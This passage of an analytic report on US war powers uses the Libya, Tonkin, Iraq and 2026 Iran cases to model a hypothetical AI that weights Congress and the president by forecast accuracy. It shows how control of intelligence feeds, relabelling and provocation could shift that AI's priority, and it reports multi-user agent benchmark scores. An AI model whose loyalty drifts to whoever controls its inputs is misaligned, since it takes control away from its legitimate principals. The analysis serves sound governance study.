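In March 2011, Barack Obama sent US forces to join an air campaign in Libya without authorization from Congress. The United States handed command to NATO on April 4 but kept refueling aircraft, supplying intelligence and carrying out some strikes, including with Predator drones. Congress had still not approved the operation when the War Powers Resolution's 60-day limit on unapproved "hostilities" ran out on May 20.

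The administration answered that there were no hostilities to withdraw from. Its report to Congress argued that the operation did not involve "sustained fighting or active exchanges of fire with hostile forces," as The Washington Times (2011) reported. Koh (2011), in *Libya and War Powers*, gave the full argument to a Senate committee. Harold Koh was the State Department's legal adviser, and began from the fact that neither Congress nor the courts had ever defined the word. Koh then described four ways in which the operation was limited:

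- US forces had a supporting role in a NATO mission to protect civilians, with a mandate from the UN Security Council.
- They had suffered no casualties and were not exchanging fire with Libyan forces.
- There were no US ground troops, so the fighting was unlikely to escalate.
- They were using far less force than in the 1999 air campaign in Kosovo.

Koh said that without any one of these limits the conclusion might have been different.

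Much of the support for this came from earlier executive branch decisions. In 1975, State and Defense Department lawyers told Congress that hostilities meant US units "actively engaged in exchanges of fire" with opposing forces. Koh pointed out that the Reagan administration had denied that US marines in Lebanon were in hostilities, although attackers killed four of them. It also did not acknowledge hostilities in Grenada, where nearly 20 Americans died. When the executive defines a word by citing its own past practice, each narrow reading becomes a precedent that makes the next one easier to defend.

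The strongest evidence against Koh came from the law's history. In a 1973 report, a House committee explained that the drafters chose "hostilities" over "armed conflict" because it was "somewhat broader in scope." Senator Richard Lugar asked whether US forces were in an armed conflict in Libya. In *Questions for the Record* (2011), Koh answered that they were for purposes of international law, but that whether they were in hostilities under the War Powers Resolution was a separate question, which depended mainly on the danger to US forces. On his reading, the same flights were part of an armed conflict under international law but did not amount to hostilities under the Resolution.

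More objective measures would not have settled the matter. The Pentagon was giving danger pay to crews who flew over Libya or served on ships within 110 nautical miles of its coast, which seems like good evidence of hostilities. But Koh noted that service members in Greece and Indonesia also received danger pay, and nobody thought there were hostilities there.

The executive branch was also divided. *President Obama Rejected DOJ and DOD Advice, and Sided with Harold Koh* (Goldsmith, 2011) relays reporting that the Pentagon's top lawyer and the acting head of the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel both thought the operation amounted to hostilities. According to Lawfare's *More on the Decline of OLC*, Koh's own office had put out a memo that reached a conclusion similar to the Pentagon's. Obama decided that the operation did not amount to hostilities. The AI would have scored the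 forecast differently depending on whether it took its labels from the Pentagon's lawyers or from the White House.

Members of Congress disagreed among themselves, so it would be unfair to call this simply a trick on them. Koh quoted the House speaker and the Senate majority leader, who belonged to different parties, as saying that the administration had complied with the law or that the law didn't apply. Meanwhile, a bipartisan group of House members was suing to stop the operation. A shared AI that asked Congress whether there were hostilities in Libya would have received more than one answer too.

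### How the label spread

Later administrations have relied on only parts of Koh's argument. By November 2025, US strikes on boats suspected of carrying drugs in the Caribbean and eastern Pacific had killed 64 people. On the day the 60-day limit would have applied, Roll Call (2025) reported that a senior official said the strikes did not rise to the level of hostilities. The explanation, according to Euronews (2025), was that drones carried out the attacks and American lives were not at risk. Koh's first limit had depended on a mandate from NATO and the Security Council, which the boat strikes lacked.

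The label can also depend on when hostilities are said to have ended. On May 1, 2026, about two months into the war with Iran, Trump told Congress that the hostilities "have terminated," because US and Iranian forces had not exchanged fire since a ceasefire on April 7. Axios' *Trump declares hostilities with Iran "terminated"* (2026) described this as resetting the 60-day clock. Less than a week later, US aircraft struck an Iranian port and the coastal city of Bandar Abbas. An American official said the strikes did not restart the war, according to Axios' *Trump upends Democrats' strategy on Iran war powers* (2026).

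In a letter that the Office of Senator Kaine (2026) released in June, 38 senators replied that the hostilities had never stopped. They disputed one of Trump's facts, saying that both sides had fired on several occasions after April 7. But they argued that hostilities would have continued even without this fire, because the US Navy was still blockading Iranian ports and a blockade is itself an act of war. They also quoted a congressional report from 1973 under which hostilities include a confrontation "in which no shots have been fired" if there is a clear danger of armed conflict. By that definition, the executive's forecast would have failed whether or not anyone had fired.

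Another method is to divide a long conflict into short ones. *Efforts to Circumvent the War Powers Resolution and the Meaning of “Hostilities”* (2026), by the Friends Committee on National Legislation, a Quaker group that lobbies against war, describes how presidents have treated attacks on the same country as separate events, each with its own 60-day limit. If Congress had forecast that hostilities would last more than two months, its forecast would be scored as wrong however long the attacks continued.

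Officials sometimes say openly why they choose a word. Trump explained in September that he avoided calling the conflict with Iran a war because "you are supposed to get approval," according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump calls it a war, then a 'military conflict.'* (2026). A belief-weighted AI would add a second motive, because the choice of word would also affect how much weight the president had.

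### Could Congress settle the definitions first?

A legislature that expected all this could define its terms before the AI started. Congress chose not to define them in 1973. Senator Jacob Javits, one of the law's main sponsors, conceded that "hostilities" was vague and said the decision "would be for the President to make." Koh argued that members did not want a rule rigid enough to hamper future presidents. The same worry would apply to the AI, because nobody can list in advance every incident that might occur in the strait.

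The branches could avoid words by forecasting raw data, such as the number of missiles that US vessels fire in a month. The theorem works with raw data, and a missile count leaves less room for argument than "hostilities" does. But no one could write by hand a prior over every possible radar track. In practice, software would sort the tracks into categories such as "approach" and "attack," and whoever controlled that software would have the power that lawyers had in 2011.

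Congress could also forecast what the executive will say. If it expects the executive to deny hostilities whatever happens, it can put the chance of a denial at 95 percent. If the executive put the chance at 80 percent and then issues the denial, its weight falls slightly, to 0.46. The executive could surprise Congress by admitting to hostilities, which would raise its weight to 0.80. But the admission could start the 60-day clock, a legal consequence that forwarding an unexpected report would not have. A label that matters outside the AI is harder to manipulate just to influence the AI. The drawback is that Congress would no longer be forecasting whether there was fighting, which was what it cared about.

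### Making a forecast come true

A president can also change the events being forecast. Suppose Congress is right that the foreign navy is hostile on half of ordinary days, but the navy is hostile on 80 percent of days when an American warship comes close. The executive forecasts an 80 percent chance of hostility every day, with or without a warship. That forecast will look bad if the United States leaves the strait alone, but excellent if it sends a patrol every day.

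The theorem handles this correctly when the AI sends the patrol. Critch and Russell calculate the probability of each observation given "Do" of the AI's past actions, which treats those actions as chosen settings rather than as evidence. The AI therefore scores each branch only on what it expected to follow from the AI's actions, not on any forecast of the actions themselves. Congress and the executive both expected a patrol to provoke the foreign navy 80 percent of the time, so reports that the navy was provoked leave the weights unchanged.

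A destroyer that takes orders from the president is different. The theorem does not treat anything a principal does after the AI starts as a choice, so the president's orders count as part of the environment, like the weather. The results after 20 typical days, with starting weights of 0.5, depend on who sends the patrol and what the AI knows about it:

| Daily patrol | How the AI treats it | Executive's weight |
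|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing to treat | 0.01 |
| The AI's own vessels | As its own action | 0.50 |
| A Navy destroyer | Unknown to the AI, and Congress's prior assumes no patrol | 0.98 |
| A Navy destroyer | As an observation that both branches forecast | 0.87 |

The last row shows why it isn't enough to tell the AI where the destroyer is. With that information, the AI applies the right forecast to the foreign navy's responses, so they no longer change the branches' weights. But it also scores how well each branch predicted the destroyer's movements, and the executive has an advantage there because it knows its own plans. If the executive gave each patrol a probability of 99 percent and Congress gave it 90 percent, the executive's weight would rise a little every morning. An AI could avoid this by leaving the president's orders unscored, as it does its own actions, but the theorem doesn't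 include that rule.

Congress could hedge against secret patrols as it could against a badly aimed satellite. If Congress assigned a prior probability of one in three to a campaign of daily patrols, the executive's odds could at most triple, and the executive's weight would stay just below the 0.75 needed for an interception. Destroyers are also hard to hide for long, but as with withheld reports, a discovery could affect the weights only if it reached the AI.

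This can happen without the executive provoking anyone on purpose. A president who sincerely expects trouble somewhere will send ships there, and the foreign navy may respond to them. The executive can even lose weight in the AI's decisions by doing its job well. If the destroyer frightened the foreign fleet into staying in port, the AI would receive quiet reports, and each one would multiply the executive's odds by 0.4 unless the executive's prior had allowed for the deterrence. A president who wanted priority would therefore have some reason to prefer provocative patrols to ones that deter.

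The Persian Gulf in 1987 and 1988 shows how these powers can combine. The Reagan administration put Kuwaiti oil tankers under the American flag so the Navy could protect them. According to Koh, this led to repeated combat with Iranian forces, yet the administration concluded that the War Powers Resolution's withdrawal rule did not apply. If a belief-weighted AI had accepted the administration's descriptions, it could have credited the executive with correctly predicting both that Iran would attack and that there would be no hostilities.

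## Three war decisions made on executive intelligence

Congress has several times had to judge a war by intelligence that the executive collected. In 1964, 2002 and 2026, that intelligence was wrong, incomplete or at odds with what the president told lawmakers. No belief-weighted AI has taken part in a war, but these cases give some idea of how much control of intelligence can change a decision that the president and Congress are supposed to share.

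Each case includes a reconstruction, using the figures from the strait, of how a belief-weighted AI would have responded to the same reports. Each branch starts with a weight of 0.5. A hostile report multiplies the executive's odds by 1.6, a quiet one multiplies them by 0.4, and the AI uses force when the executive's weight passes 0.75. Neither branch ever stated such forecasts, so the results show which reports would have mattered and in which direction, but not what would have happened.

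### The second attack in the Gulf of Tonkin, 1964

On August 2, 1964, North Vietnamese torpedo boats attacked the *Maddox*, an American destroyer that was collecting signals intelligence (intercepted communications and radar signals) off their coast. Two nights later, the *Maddox* and another destroyer, the *Turner Joy*, reported a second attack. Lyndon Johnson ordered air strikes on North Vietnam within hours. On August 7, Congress passed the Gulf of Tonkin Resolution, by 416 to 0 in the House and 88 to 2 in the Senate. The resolution supported "all necessary measures" to repel attacks on US forces, and Johnson later relied on it to fight a much larger war.

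The second attack never happened. *Skunks, Bogies, Silent Hounds, and the Flying Fish* reconstructs that night's events from a large set of records, including 122 relevant intelligence reports. Robert Hanyok, a historian at the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, wrote the study for the agency's classified journal.

The first warning that night came from a Marine listening post at Phu Bai, in South Vietnam, which had intercepted part of a message about preparing boats for "military operations." The message named no target, but the analysts added that the operation was against the American patrol. A Navy station in the Philippines translated the same message as an order to refuel a damaged boat. The Navy analysts gave their version a lower priority, so it came out about two hours after the destroyers had stopped shooting. Phu Bai corrected itself sooner,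 reporting almost as the destroyers opened fire that the torpedo boats it had warned about were waiting for a tow.

At sea, targets kept appearing on the radar screens and vanishing. The *Turner Joy* fired more than 300 rounds, while pilots overhead saw no boats. The crews reported over two dozen torpedoes, but their sonar was mostly picking up the noise of the destroyers' own sharp turns. Within an hour after the shooting ended, the patrol's commander, John Herrick, reported that the action "leaves many doubts."

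According to Hanyok's timeline, Johnson had approved the air strikes by 2:00 p.m. At 2:33, the NSA issued a translation in which a North Vietnamese officer appeared to report shooting down two planes and losing two ships. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara and the Joint Chiefs of Staff (the heads of the armed services) met before 5:00 to decide whether the attack had been real. They relied on five pieces of evidence. Two came from that single translation, which the NSA had made by combining two unrelated messages.

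The administration gave Congress a much simpler account, in which North Vietnam had twice attacked American ships in international waters without provocation. McNamara assured the Senate that the patrols had nothing to do with South Vietnamese commando raids on the same coast. Hanyok agrees that nobody ran the two programs as one operation, but the patrols gathered intelligence that the raids' planners could use. Staff at listening posts also knew that the patrols were meant to "stimulate and record" North Vietnamese reactions, so a forecast of such a reaction could be partly self-fulfilling.

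Over the following weeks, the NSA left nearly 90 percent of the relevant signals intelligence out of its summaries and its October report on the incident. The omitted material showed that the North Vietnamese navy had spent the night salvaging boats. People at the agency wanted to back up the Navy's claim, and they also kept the full record from the White House. Hanyok doesn't call this a conspiracy. The agency's policy director disputed some of Hanyok's statements in NSA's *The Gulf of Tonkin Mystery* (2005), but accepted that Hanyok had strengthened the case that there was no attack.

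The reconstruction counts three reports from that day as hostile: the Phu Bai warning, the destroyers' report that they were under attack, and the NSA translation. It counts three as quiet: the report about the tow, the Navy's translation about refueling, and Herrick's doubts.

| Reports the AI receives | Executive's weight |
|---|---|
| All six | 0.21 |
| The three hostile reports and Herrick's doubts | 0.62 |
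| The same four, with the NSA translation counted twice | 0.72 |
| The three hostile reports only | 0.80 |

The evidence McNamara had that afternoon was close to the second or third row, and the evidence Congress heard was close to the last. The AI would therefore have used force on Congress's evidence but not on McNamara's. Counting one translation as two pieces of evidence would have brought the AI much closer to using force, even though nobody hid or forged anything in that step.

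The order of the reports would also have mattered. Intelligence agencies send alarming messages first. If an AI had received only the warning and the destroyers' call by 10:00 that morning, it would have put the executive's weight at 0.72, and the refueling translation was still hours away. So even an agency that eventually forwards every report can bias an AI that decides within an hour.

It is less clear that the intelligence drove Johnson's decision. He approved the strikes half an hour before the NSA issued its key translation, during an election campaign against Barry Goldwater, a known hawk. Hanyok mentions a suggestion that Johnson used the first warning as an excuse to get a resolution through Congress. But Hanyok finds it hard to imagine the strikes going ahead without the intercepts, since nearly all the other evidence was proving unreliable by the afternoon.

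### The Iraq estimate, 2002

Congress had more time and much better access before the invasion of Iraq. In September 2002, while George W. Bush's administration was asking for authority to use force, senators on the intelligence committee requested a National Intelligence Estimate on Iraq's weapons from the CIA's director, George Tenet. Such an estimate gives the combined judgment of all the intelligence agencies and usually takes months, but the agencies finished this one in a few weeks. Rockefeller (2008), in *Prewar Iraq Intelligence*, told the Senate that it arrived three days before the expected vote. The Hill's *Few senators read Iraq NIE report* puts its release ten days before the vote.

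The agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear program, but they also recorded disagreements. The State Department's intelligence bureau argued that Iraq was not rebuilding the nuclear program, and the Energy Department argued that some aluminum tubes Iraq wanted were probably not for nuclear use, according to a later Senate report excerpted by the Senate Democratic Caucus. The Air Force's intelligence director disputed the judgment that Iraqi drones were probably meant to spread biological weapons.

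The public saw a white paper instead, which officials had started in May at the request of the White House's National Security Council and later merged with parts of the estimate. Los Angeles Times' *Key Revisions Were Made to CIA Document* compares the two versions:

| Subject | Classified estimate | Public white paper |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical stockpile | Probably 100 to 500 metric tons, "although we have little specific information" | Probably a few hundred metric tons, with no warning about the evidence |
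| Chemical production | "We assess that" Iraq has resumed it | Iraq has resumed it |
| Biological weapons | Iraq could deliver them with missiles, sprayers or covert operatives | The same, "including potentially against the U.S. homeland" |
| Drones | Probably for biological weapons, but the Air Force disagrees | No mention of the Air Force's view |

Intelligence officials told Senate staff that they had removed phrases such as "we assess" for "purely stylistic reasons," because the white paper would represent the whole government. That may explain the removed phrases, but it doesn't explain the added words about the US homeland. According to a committee aide, neither Tenet nor the official who oversaw the estimate knew who had inserted them. Senator Jay Rockefeller, a Democrat, pointed out that the changes all made Iraq look more dangerous.

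The classified version of the estimate, with its dissents, was available to every member of Congress and to staff with clearances. Few seem to have read it. In 2007, The Hill asked senators who had voted in 2002, and 22 said they had read all 92 pages. A former intelligence staffer was certain the true number was below 10. The Washington Post had reported six, based on sign-in logs, but the committee later said no record existed. Many senators relied on summaries and on briefings from the officials who were arguing for war. John Kerry, who voted for the resolution, did not read the full estimate "because I got it from them straight."

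The House authorized the war by 296 to 133 and the Senate by 77 to 23. Bob Graham, who chaired the Senate intelligence committee, voted no and cited the dissents in the estimate, according to PolitiFact's *When a briefing isn't as good as a book*. Patrick Leahy also found enough in the estimate to vote against the war, but Pat Roberts said it had convinced him that Iraq had the weapons.

Investigators found no such weapons after the invasion. *Iraq Intelligence Failures* (Kerr, 2004) reported that in July 2004 the Senate committee concluded that the estimate's main judgments were either overstated or not supported by the underlying intelligence. By that account, the agencies had given both branches a wrong answer, so the executive had not simply hidden a correct one from Congress.

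The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004) also describes how hard it was to get the contrary evidence. The agencies first gave the committee about 15,000 pages behind their assessments. In late October 2003, its staff asked for anything that contradicted those assessments. The agencies replied that they were working on it and had found six more volumes of material that supported their assessments. The contradictory intelligence arrived in late November. The White House refused to show the committee the president's daily intelligence briefs, even those limited to Iraq's weapons and its links to terrorists, so the committee couldn't fully determine whether the agencies had properly informed the president's officials.

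A second investigation, completed in June 2008, compared officials' public statements with the intelligence they had at the time. Bush's claim that Iraq "possesses biological and chemical weapons" largely matched the agencies' assessments, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Verdict mixed on Iraq claims*. Some of the claims about nuclear weapons did too, although they left out the agencies' disagreements. The intelligence did not support the claim that Iraq and al-Qaeda were partners. Rockefeller, who chaired the committee by then, said the executive could declassify whatever helped its case, while anyone who disclosed the rest risked prosecution.

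The committee adopted this report 10 to 5. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Senate war report rebukes Bush, Cheney*, Republican members complained that the officials criticized in the report had no chance to respond. The Republicans also quoted Rockefeller, Hillary Clinton and other Democrats describing the Iraqi threat in much the same language as the administration.

In this reconstruction, a belief-weighted AI that received the estimate's claims about chemical weapons, biological weapons, the nuclear program and drones as four hostile reports would have raised the executive's weight to 0.87. If it had also counted the dissents from the State Department, the Energy Department and the Air Force as three quiet reports, the weight would have been only 0.30. The designers of the AI's feed would have had to choose whether a dissent in a footnote counts as an observation, and that technical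 choice could have determined which branch's goals had more weight.

The AI would eventually have corrected itself, but only after American troops were already in Baghdad. Four failed searches after the invasion, one for each claim, would have cut the executive's weight from 0.87 to 0.14.

This reconstruction also assumes that Congress was more doubtful than the president, but the Republicans' quotations suggest that many members weren't. If both branches had given each claim the same probability, the weights would have stayed at 0.5, and the bad intelligence would have misled the AI about Iraq without giving the executive any priority.

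### A leaked assessment of the Iran strikes, 2025

The agencies had mostly supported the president's claims about weapons in Iraq, but they publicly contradicted the president on Iran. In March 2025, Tulsi Gabbard, then the director of national intelligence, testified that Iran "is not building a nuclear weapon." Trump said in June that she was wrong, and US forces bombed three Iranian nuclear sites that month.

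Trump announced that the strikes had "obliterated" the sites. Within days, reporters obtained a preliminary assessment by the Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's intelligence service, that the strikes had delayed Iran's program by only a few months. The administration objected that the assessment was early and that the agency had low confidence in it. CIA director John Ratcliffe then said that newer intelligence showed severe damage and that Iran would need years to rebuild several key facilities. Both views came from the executive branch, and outsiders could not tell which agency had better evidence.

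The administration had planned to brief both chambers three days after Trump's announcement, but it postponed the briefings until later that week. It also said it would share less classified material with Congress because of the leak. More than a year later, a Reuters story carried by NDTV, *US Intelligence Sharing On Iran, Other Threats Slowed Under Trump*, reported that lawmakers and their staff briefly received no intelligence reports from Gabbard's office after the June strikes, and again after US forces captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in January 2026. Gabbard's team had accused lawmakers of leaking to the press.

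A government that has just bombed another country has more reason than usual to worry about leaks. But the June 2025 pause came while two agencies disagreed about whether the bombing had worked. An interruption of a few days does little harm to a committee that holds hearings once a month, but it could do much more harm to an AI.

Suppose the executive had given each damage report an 80 percent chance of showing a delay of years, and Congress had given it 50 percent. The leaked Pentagon assessment would have lowered the executive's weight to 0.29, and the CIA's view would then have raised it to 0.39. If the agencies had kept the Pentagon assessment out of the feed, the CIA's view alone would have raised the weight to 0.62.

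### The war with Iran, 2026

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on February 28, 2026, this time starting a war, and Trump did not ask Congress to authorize it. The next day, the White House said the campaign was meant to eliminate an "imminent nuclear threat," according to *Sen. Ossoff Presses Director of National Intelligence on Imminent Threat*, published by Sen. Jon Ossoff's office. Time (2026) reported that Trump told congressional leaders on March 4 that without the attack, Iran would have had a nuclear weapon within two weeks. The White House also suggested that Iran had been about to strike American forces.

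The heads of the intelligence agencies first answered questions about the war in public on March 18. Gabbard had told the Senate intelligence committee in writing that the 2025 strikes had obliterated Iran's enrichment program and that Iran had made "no efforts" to rebuild it. Enrichment turns uranium into fuel for reactors or, if taken far enough, for bombs. When she spoke, Gabbard left out both claims and said only that Iran was trying to recover from severe damage.

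Mark Warner, the committee's senior Democrat, asked why. Gabbard answered that time was running short, and Warner replied that Gabbard had left out "the parts that contradict the president," according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Gabbard later confirmed to Senator Jon Ossoff that the written version was the agencies' assessment, but wouldn't say whether Iran had posed an imminent nuclear threat, saying only the president could determine that. Gabbard repeated this to a House committee, where Jimmy Gomez asked why the agencies' leaders had jobs in that case, according to ABC News' *Gabbard doubles down on deferring to Trump*.

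Gabbard's position has some merit, because whether a threat is imminent depends partly on how much risk a country will accept, and voters elect presidents, not analysts, to decide that. But the senators were also asking factual questions, such as whether Iran was weeks from a weapon, and intelligence agencies exist to estimate the answers.

Ratcliffe's testimony was closer to the president's position. He told the committee that Iran had "posed an immediate threat at this time" and had plans to attack American interests in the region. Roll Call's *Threats hearing leaves unanswered questions on Iran war* (2026) noted that having plans to attack is different from being about to carry them out. Senators of both parties had heard no evidence that an imminent Iranian strike had prompted the war. Ratcliffe also testified that Iran had been unable and unwilling to enrich uranium to 60 percent since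 the 2025 strikes, according to ABC News (2026). Bomb material is usually enriched to about 90 percent. Joe Kent, who ran the National Counterterrorism Center, resigned over the war in March and said Iran had posed no imminent threat.

The witnesses refused to answer some questions or deferred them to a classified session. They would not say whether Trump had asked before the war how likely Iran was to close the Strait of Hormuz. Congress also did not have anything like the 2002 estimate to consult. The CIA had stopped co-writing assessments with the National Intelligence Council, which combines the agencies' views. Five current and former officials told Reuters none of the council's assessments had focused on the war. The CIA said it "participates fully" in the process, and an official in the intelligence director's office said the number of assessments was close to historical levels.

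The restrictions continued after the fighting slowed. The Atlantic reported on a March memo in which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told officials not to support congressional trips to the region without his personal approval. According to a summary in Minval Politika's *Пентагон засекретил ущерб от иранских ударов даже для Конгресса*, the Pentagon later kept two senators, one from each party, from visiting a base in Qatar that Iran had hit. The Congressional Budget Office got no reply to its questions and had to estimate the value of lost equipment from public sources. The regional military command did talk to members of Congress, and counted about 60 meetings, calls and other contacts with them over the year.

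Suppose that just before the war, the executive gave an 80 percent chance that intelligence would show Iran rebuilding its enrichment program, and Congress gave 50 percent. Suppose the executive also put the chance of an "imminent threat" at 60 percent, and Congress at 20 percent. Gabbard's testimony would settle the first forecast. The president would settle the second if the AI accepted Gabbard's view that the president decides whether a threat is imminent.

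| What the AI records | Executive's weight |
|---|---|
| Written testimony: no rebuilding | 0.29 |
| Written testimony, plus the president's finding of an imminent threat | 0.55 |
| Spoken testimony, read as rebuilding | 0.62 |
| Spoken testimony, plus the president's finding | 0.83 |

The AI would have used force only in the last case, which requires both a shortened statement and the president's own label. Gabbard's written testimony would have protected Congress reasonably well if it had reached the feed. The testimony is also a rare example of a missing passage that anyone could check, because the committee had the full text.

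The result would have differed if the branches had fixed their priors in June 2025, just after Trump announced that the sites were obliterated. An executive that believed this would have put the chance of rebuilding at perhaps 20 percent. The written testimony would then have confirmed its forecast and *raised* its weight to 0.62, even though the same testimony weakened its case for war. The added weight would have done little to favor war, because the AI judges the executive's goals by the executive's own prior, under which Iran had little left to bomb. With fixed priors, the executive couldn't claim credit for destroying the program in 2025 and then treat it as an urgent threat in 2026.

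### Votes that did not end the war

On May 1, Trump told Congress in a letter that a ceasefire had "terminated" hostilities, but the letter also made clear that the war might be far from over, according to PBS News' *Trump says deadline for Congress to approve Iran war doesn't apply* (2026). In July, he declared the ceasefire over and notified Congress that military action had restarted, according to CBS News' *Military action against Iran formally restarted last week, Trump told lawmakers*.

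Suppose the executive had forecast an 80 percent chance that hostilities would end within 60 days, and Congress had forecast 40 percent. If the AI had accepted the May notice, the executive's odds would have doubled, raising the executive's weight from 0.83 to 0.91 in the worst case above. The renewed strikes in July would not have cancelled that gain, because the AI would have scored them as a new event, against each branch's forecasts about the war restarting.

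Congress, meanwhile, kept voting:

- In May, the House tied 212 to 212 on a measure to stop the war until Congress authorized it, so the measure failed, according to Khaleej Times' *US House narrowly rejects bid to rein in Trump Iran war powers* (2026).
- In June, the Senate adopted a House resolution against the war by 50 to 48, as Weiss, in *Congress rebukes Iran conflict, Trump with war powers resolution*, reported. No such measure on Iran had passed both chambers before.
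- In July, the House passed another resolution by 214 to 208, but the Senate narrowly rejected a similar one, according to KIRO 7's *House again passes a resolution seeking to halt military action in Iran*.
- In November, after Republicans lost heavily in the midterm elections, the Senate rejected a House resolution by 48 to 51.

The June resolution did not go to the president for signature, and the White House treated it as having no legal force. Thom Tillis, a Republican who had supported an earlier measure, voted against the November one because it was "just a statement from Congress," according to CBS News' *Iran war powers measure again falls short in Senate*.

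These votes are the best evidence in the three cases against the idea that whoever controls the intelligence controls the decision. By late March, lawmakers knew that the agencies had seen no effort to rebuild enrichment. Most Republicans supported the war anyway, and some gave reasons that didn't depend on an imminent threat. Senator Mike Rounds cited Iran's growing stock of missiles, its nuclear intentions and its support for militant groups. When majorities in both chambers objected, they had no legally effective way to stop the president without his signature or a two-thirds vote, and better intelligence would not have given them one.

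A belief-weighted AI would remove that obstacle, because Congress's weight would count in every decision without another vote. It would also make the intelligence matter more than it did in 2026. A senator can read Gabbard's written statement and still support the war out of party loyalty, or hear the spoken one and still oppose it, but the AI would change the weights according to whichever version it received.

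### How late the corrections came

In all three cases, someone inside the government contradicted the official account, much sooner each time. The NSA released Hanyok's study in 2005, 41 years after the Gulf of Tonkin vote, although outside writers had doubted the second attack since the late 1960s. The Senate committee published its first Iraq report 21 months after Congress authorized the invasion. Gabbard's written statement on Iran came 18 days into the war.

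According to the National Security Archive, a private research group that collects declassified documents, senior NSA officials tried to keep Hanyok's study secret, reportedly because they feared comparisons with the intelligence on Iraq. Congress had repealed the Tonkin resolution in 1971, long before it could read the study, but American forces kept fighting in Vietnam until 1973.

A late correction might help a shared AI more than it helped Congress in 1964 or 2002. Congress voted once and could not take back the invasion it had authorized. The AI near the strait makes a new decision about every ship, so a correction after 18 days would still improve all its later decisions. It would not undo the earlier boardings or a war that one of them had started.

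After the 2004 report, some senators said they would be harder to persuade next time. Gordon Smith, a Republican who had voted for the Iraq war, said Congress would insist on "more concrete facts" before another preemptive attack, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Some in Congress Rethinking War Vote Based on False Data*. In 2026, Trump went to war without asking Congress for a vote, so the administration did not have to produce such facts beforehand.

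## Whether priority would drift, and to whom

The executive controlled most of what Congress knew in 1964, 2002 and 2026, but that alone would not give a president lasting control of a shared AI. For priority to drift predictably toward the president, five premises have to be true:

1. The AI gives more priority to whichever branch better predicts its observations.
2. The executive's forecasts of the intelligence feed are closer to the truth than Congress's.
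3. Congress does not allow for this advantage when it agrees to the system.
4. The weights persist, so each gain adds to earlier ones.
5. The executive and its agencies act as one principal.

If only the last premise is false, the executive's weight still rises, but the intelligence agencies may decide how the AI uses it.

### Would a real AI weight its principals by their beliefs?

No publicly known AI does. The best evidence on how current models serve several people at once comes from Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*. They tested 26 language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, on a benchmark called Muses-Bench. It has three kinds of office task:

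- Between two and ten users give one model instructions, some of which conflict. Each user has an authority level, from 1 for an intern up to 10 for a chief executive, and the higher level wins any conflict. One test scores which requests the model accepts, and another scores how well it carries them out.
- The model guards a restricted resource, such as a salary database. It must serve authorized users and refuse everyone else, including people who falsely claim permission or say the matter is urgent.
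- The model schedules a meeting for people who either state their availability at the start or reveal it only when the model asks.

The scores below are out of 100. The score for choosing requests falls when a model accepts a request it should refuse, or refuses one it should accept.

| Model | Choosing requests | Carrying them out | Keeping secrets | Serving authorized users | Scheduling meetings |
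|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 89.0 | 92.2 | 98.1 | 92.9 | 80.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.9 | 93.1 | 91.1 | 84.1 | 69.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 97.3 | 93.4 | 98.6 | 73.9 | 64.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.9 | 89.3 | 99.9 | 60.4 | 68.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 57.1 | 82.5 | 100.0 | 61.2 | 59.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 14.8 | 29.8 | 82.2 | 59.2 | 23.0 |

The best models usually ranked their users correctly, but not reliably enough for a decision about war. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest scores on both instruction tests, yet in 40 of 368 conflicts it failed to do something a top-ranked user required. Nearly all the models became less accurate when users disagreed. GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 94.2 to 86.8, and Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 86 to 62. Models could also get worse during long conversations. Claude Sonnet 5's score for keeping secrets fell from 99.7 in the first round to 91.1 by the tenth.

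GPT-5.1 scored 94.5 for choosing requests, but its successor, GPT-5.2, scored 57.1, largely because it left out more than half of the requests it should have accepted. If a shared military AI ran on such a model, a routine software update could change how it treated the two branches, even without any new observation or law.

Yang and colleagues also tested whether job titles affect a model's priorities. They gave the highest authority to the user with the most junior title and told the models to go by the stated authority. Three of the four models were about as accurate as before, but Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy fell by 6.7 points. A model influenced by titles might favor a commander in chief over a committee chair, regardless of what the statute required. Yang and colleagues also warn that models may favor users who write assertively or appear often. Executive officials would probably send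 the shared AI orders every day, while Congress would seldom write to it. Priority might therefore move toward the executive even if the AI didn't score anyone's forecasts, and Congress would have no recorded weight to check.

Muses-Bench fixes each user's authority in advance, so it does not test belief weighting, in which users earn priority by predicting well. Yang and colleagues leave more general ways of combining people's goals to future work. Ordinary software could calculate the weights for a belief-weighted AI, but the model would have to act on a split such as 0.72 to 0.28, which is harder than obeying whoever ranks higher. Clearer instructions might not be enough. When the researchers added a list of users and a procedure for resolving conflicts, one model improved by 7.3 points and another got worse by 5.8.

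The branches could also adopt something like belief weighting without intending to. Critch and Russell expect contracts between people with different beliefs to settle bets implicitly. For example, a statute might let the AI intercept ships only after three hostile reports in a week. Congress might accept this because it thinks three such reports are unlikely, and the president might accept it for the opposite reason. The statute would contain no weights, but whoever controlled the reports would still control the interceptions. This would do less damage, though, because hostile reports would not give the president more say over the naval patrol or anything else the statute left out.

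The first premise is therefore false for known systems, and the rest of the argument applies only if somebody chooses to make it true.

### The executive's advantage and Congress's foresight

The AI scores predictions of what it will *receive*, and executive agencies decide much of that. This could give executive officials a forecasting advantage even if they don't understand foreign navies any better than others do. An official who knows where the satellite will point next month, and which reports will be withheld from the AI, could outscore a much better forecaster who doesn't. Secret information made little difference in the available studies, but those were mostly about predicting wars and elections.

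If Congress foresees this advantage, it can cancel it by copying the executive's forecast, hedging its own or asking for a larger starting weight. Drift therefore requires an outsider to know something that Congress left out of its prior. Congress could leave it out even if many members knew it. Members of the president's party may not want to vote for a forecast that assumes the president's agencies will hide reports. Others may not study the details. Few senators seem to have read the 92-page Iraq estimate in 2002, and a prior covering years of naval reports would be much longer.

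Both premises are plausible but uncertain. They are most likely to hold for secret sources and least likely to hold for routine surveillance, where Congress knows how many reports to expect.

### How long the weights would last

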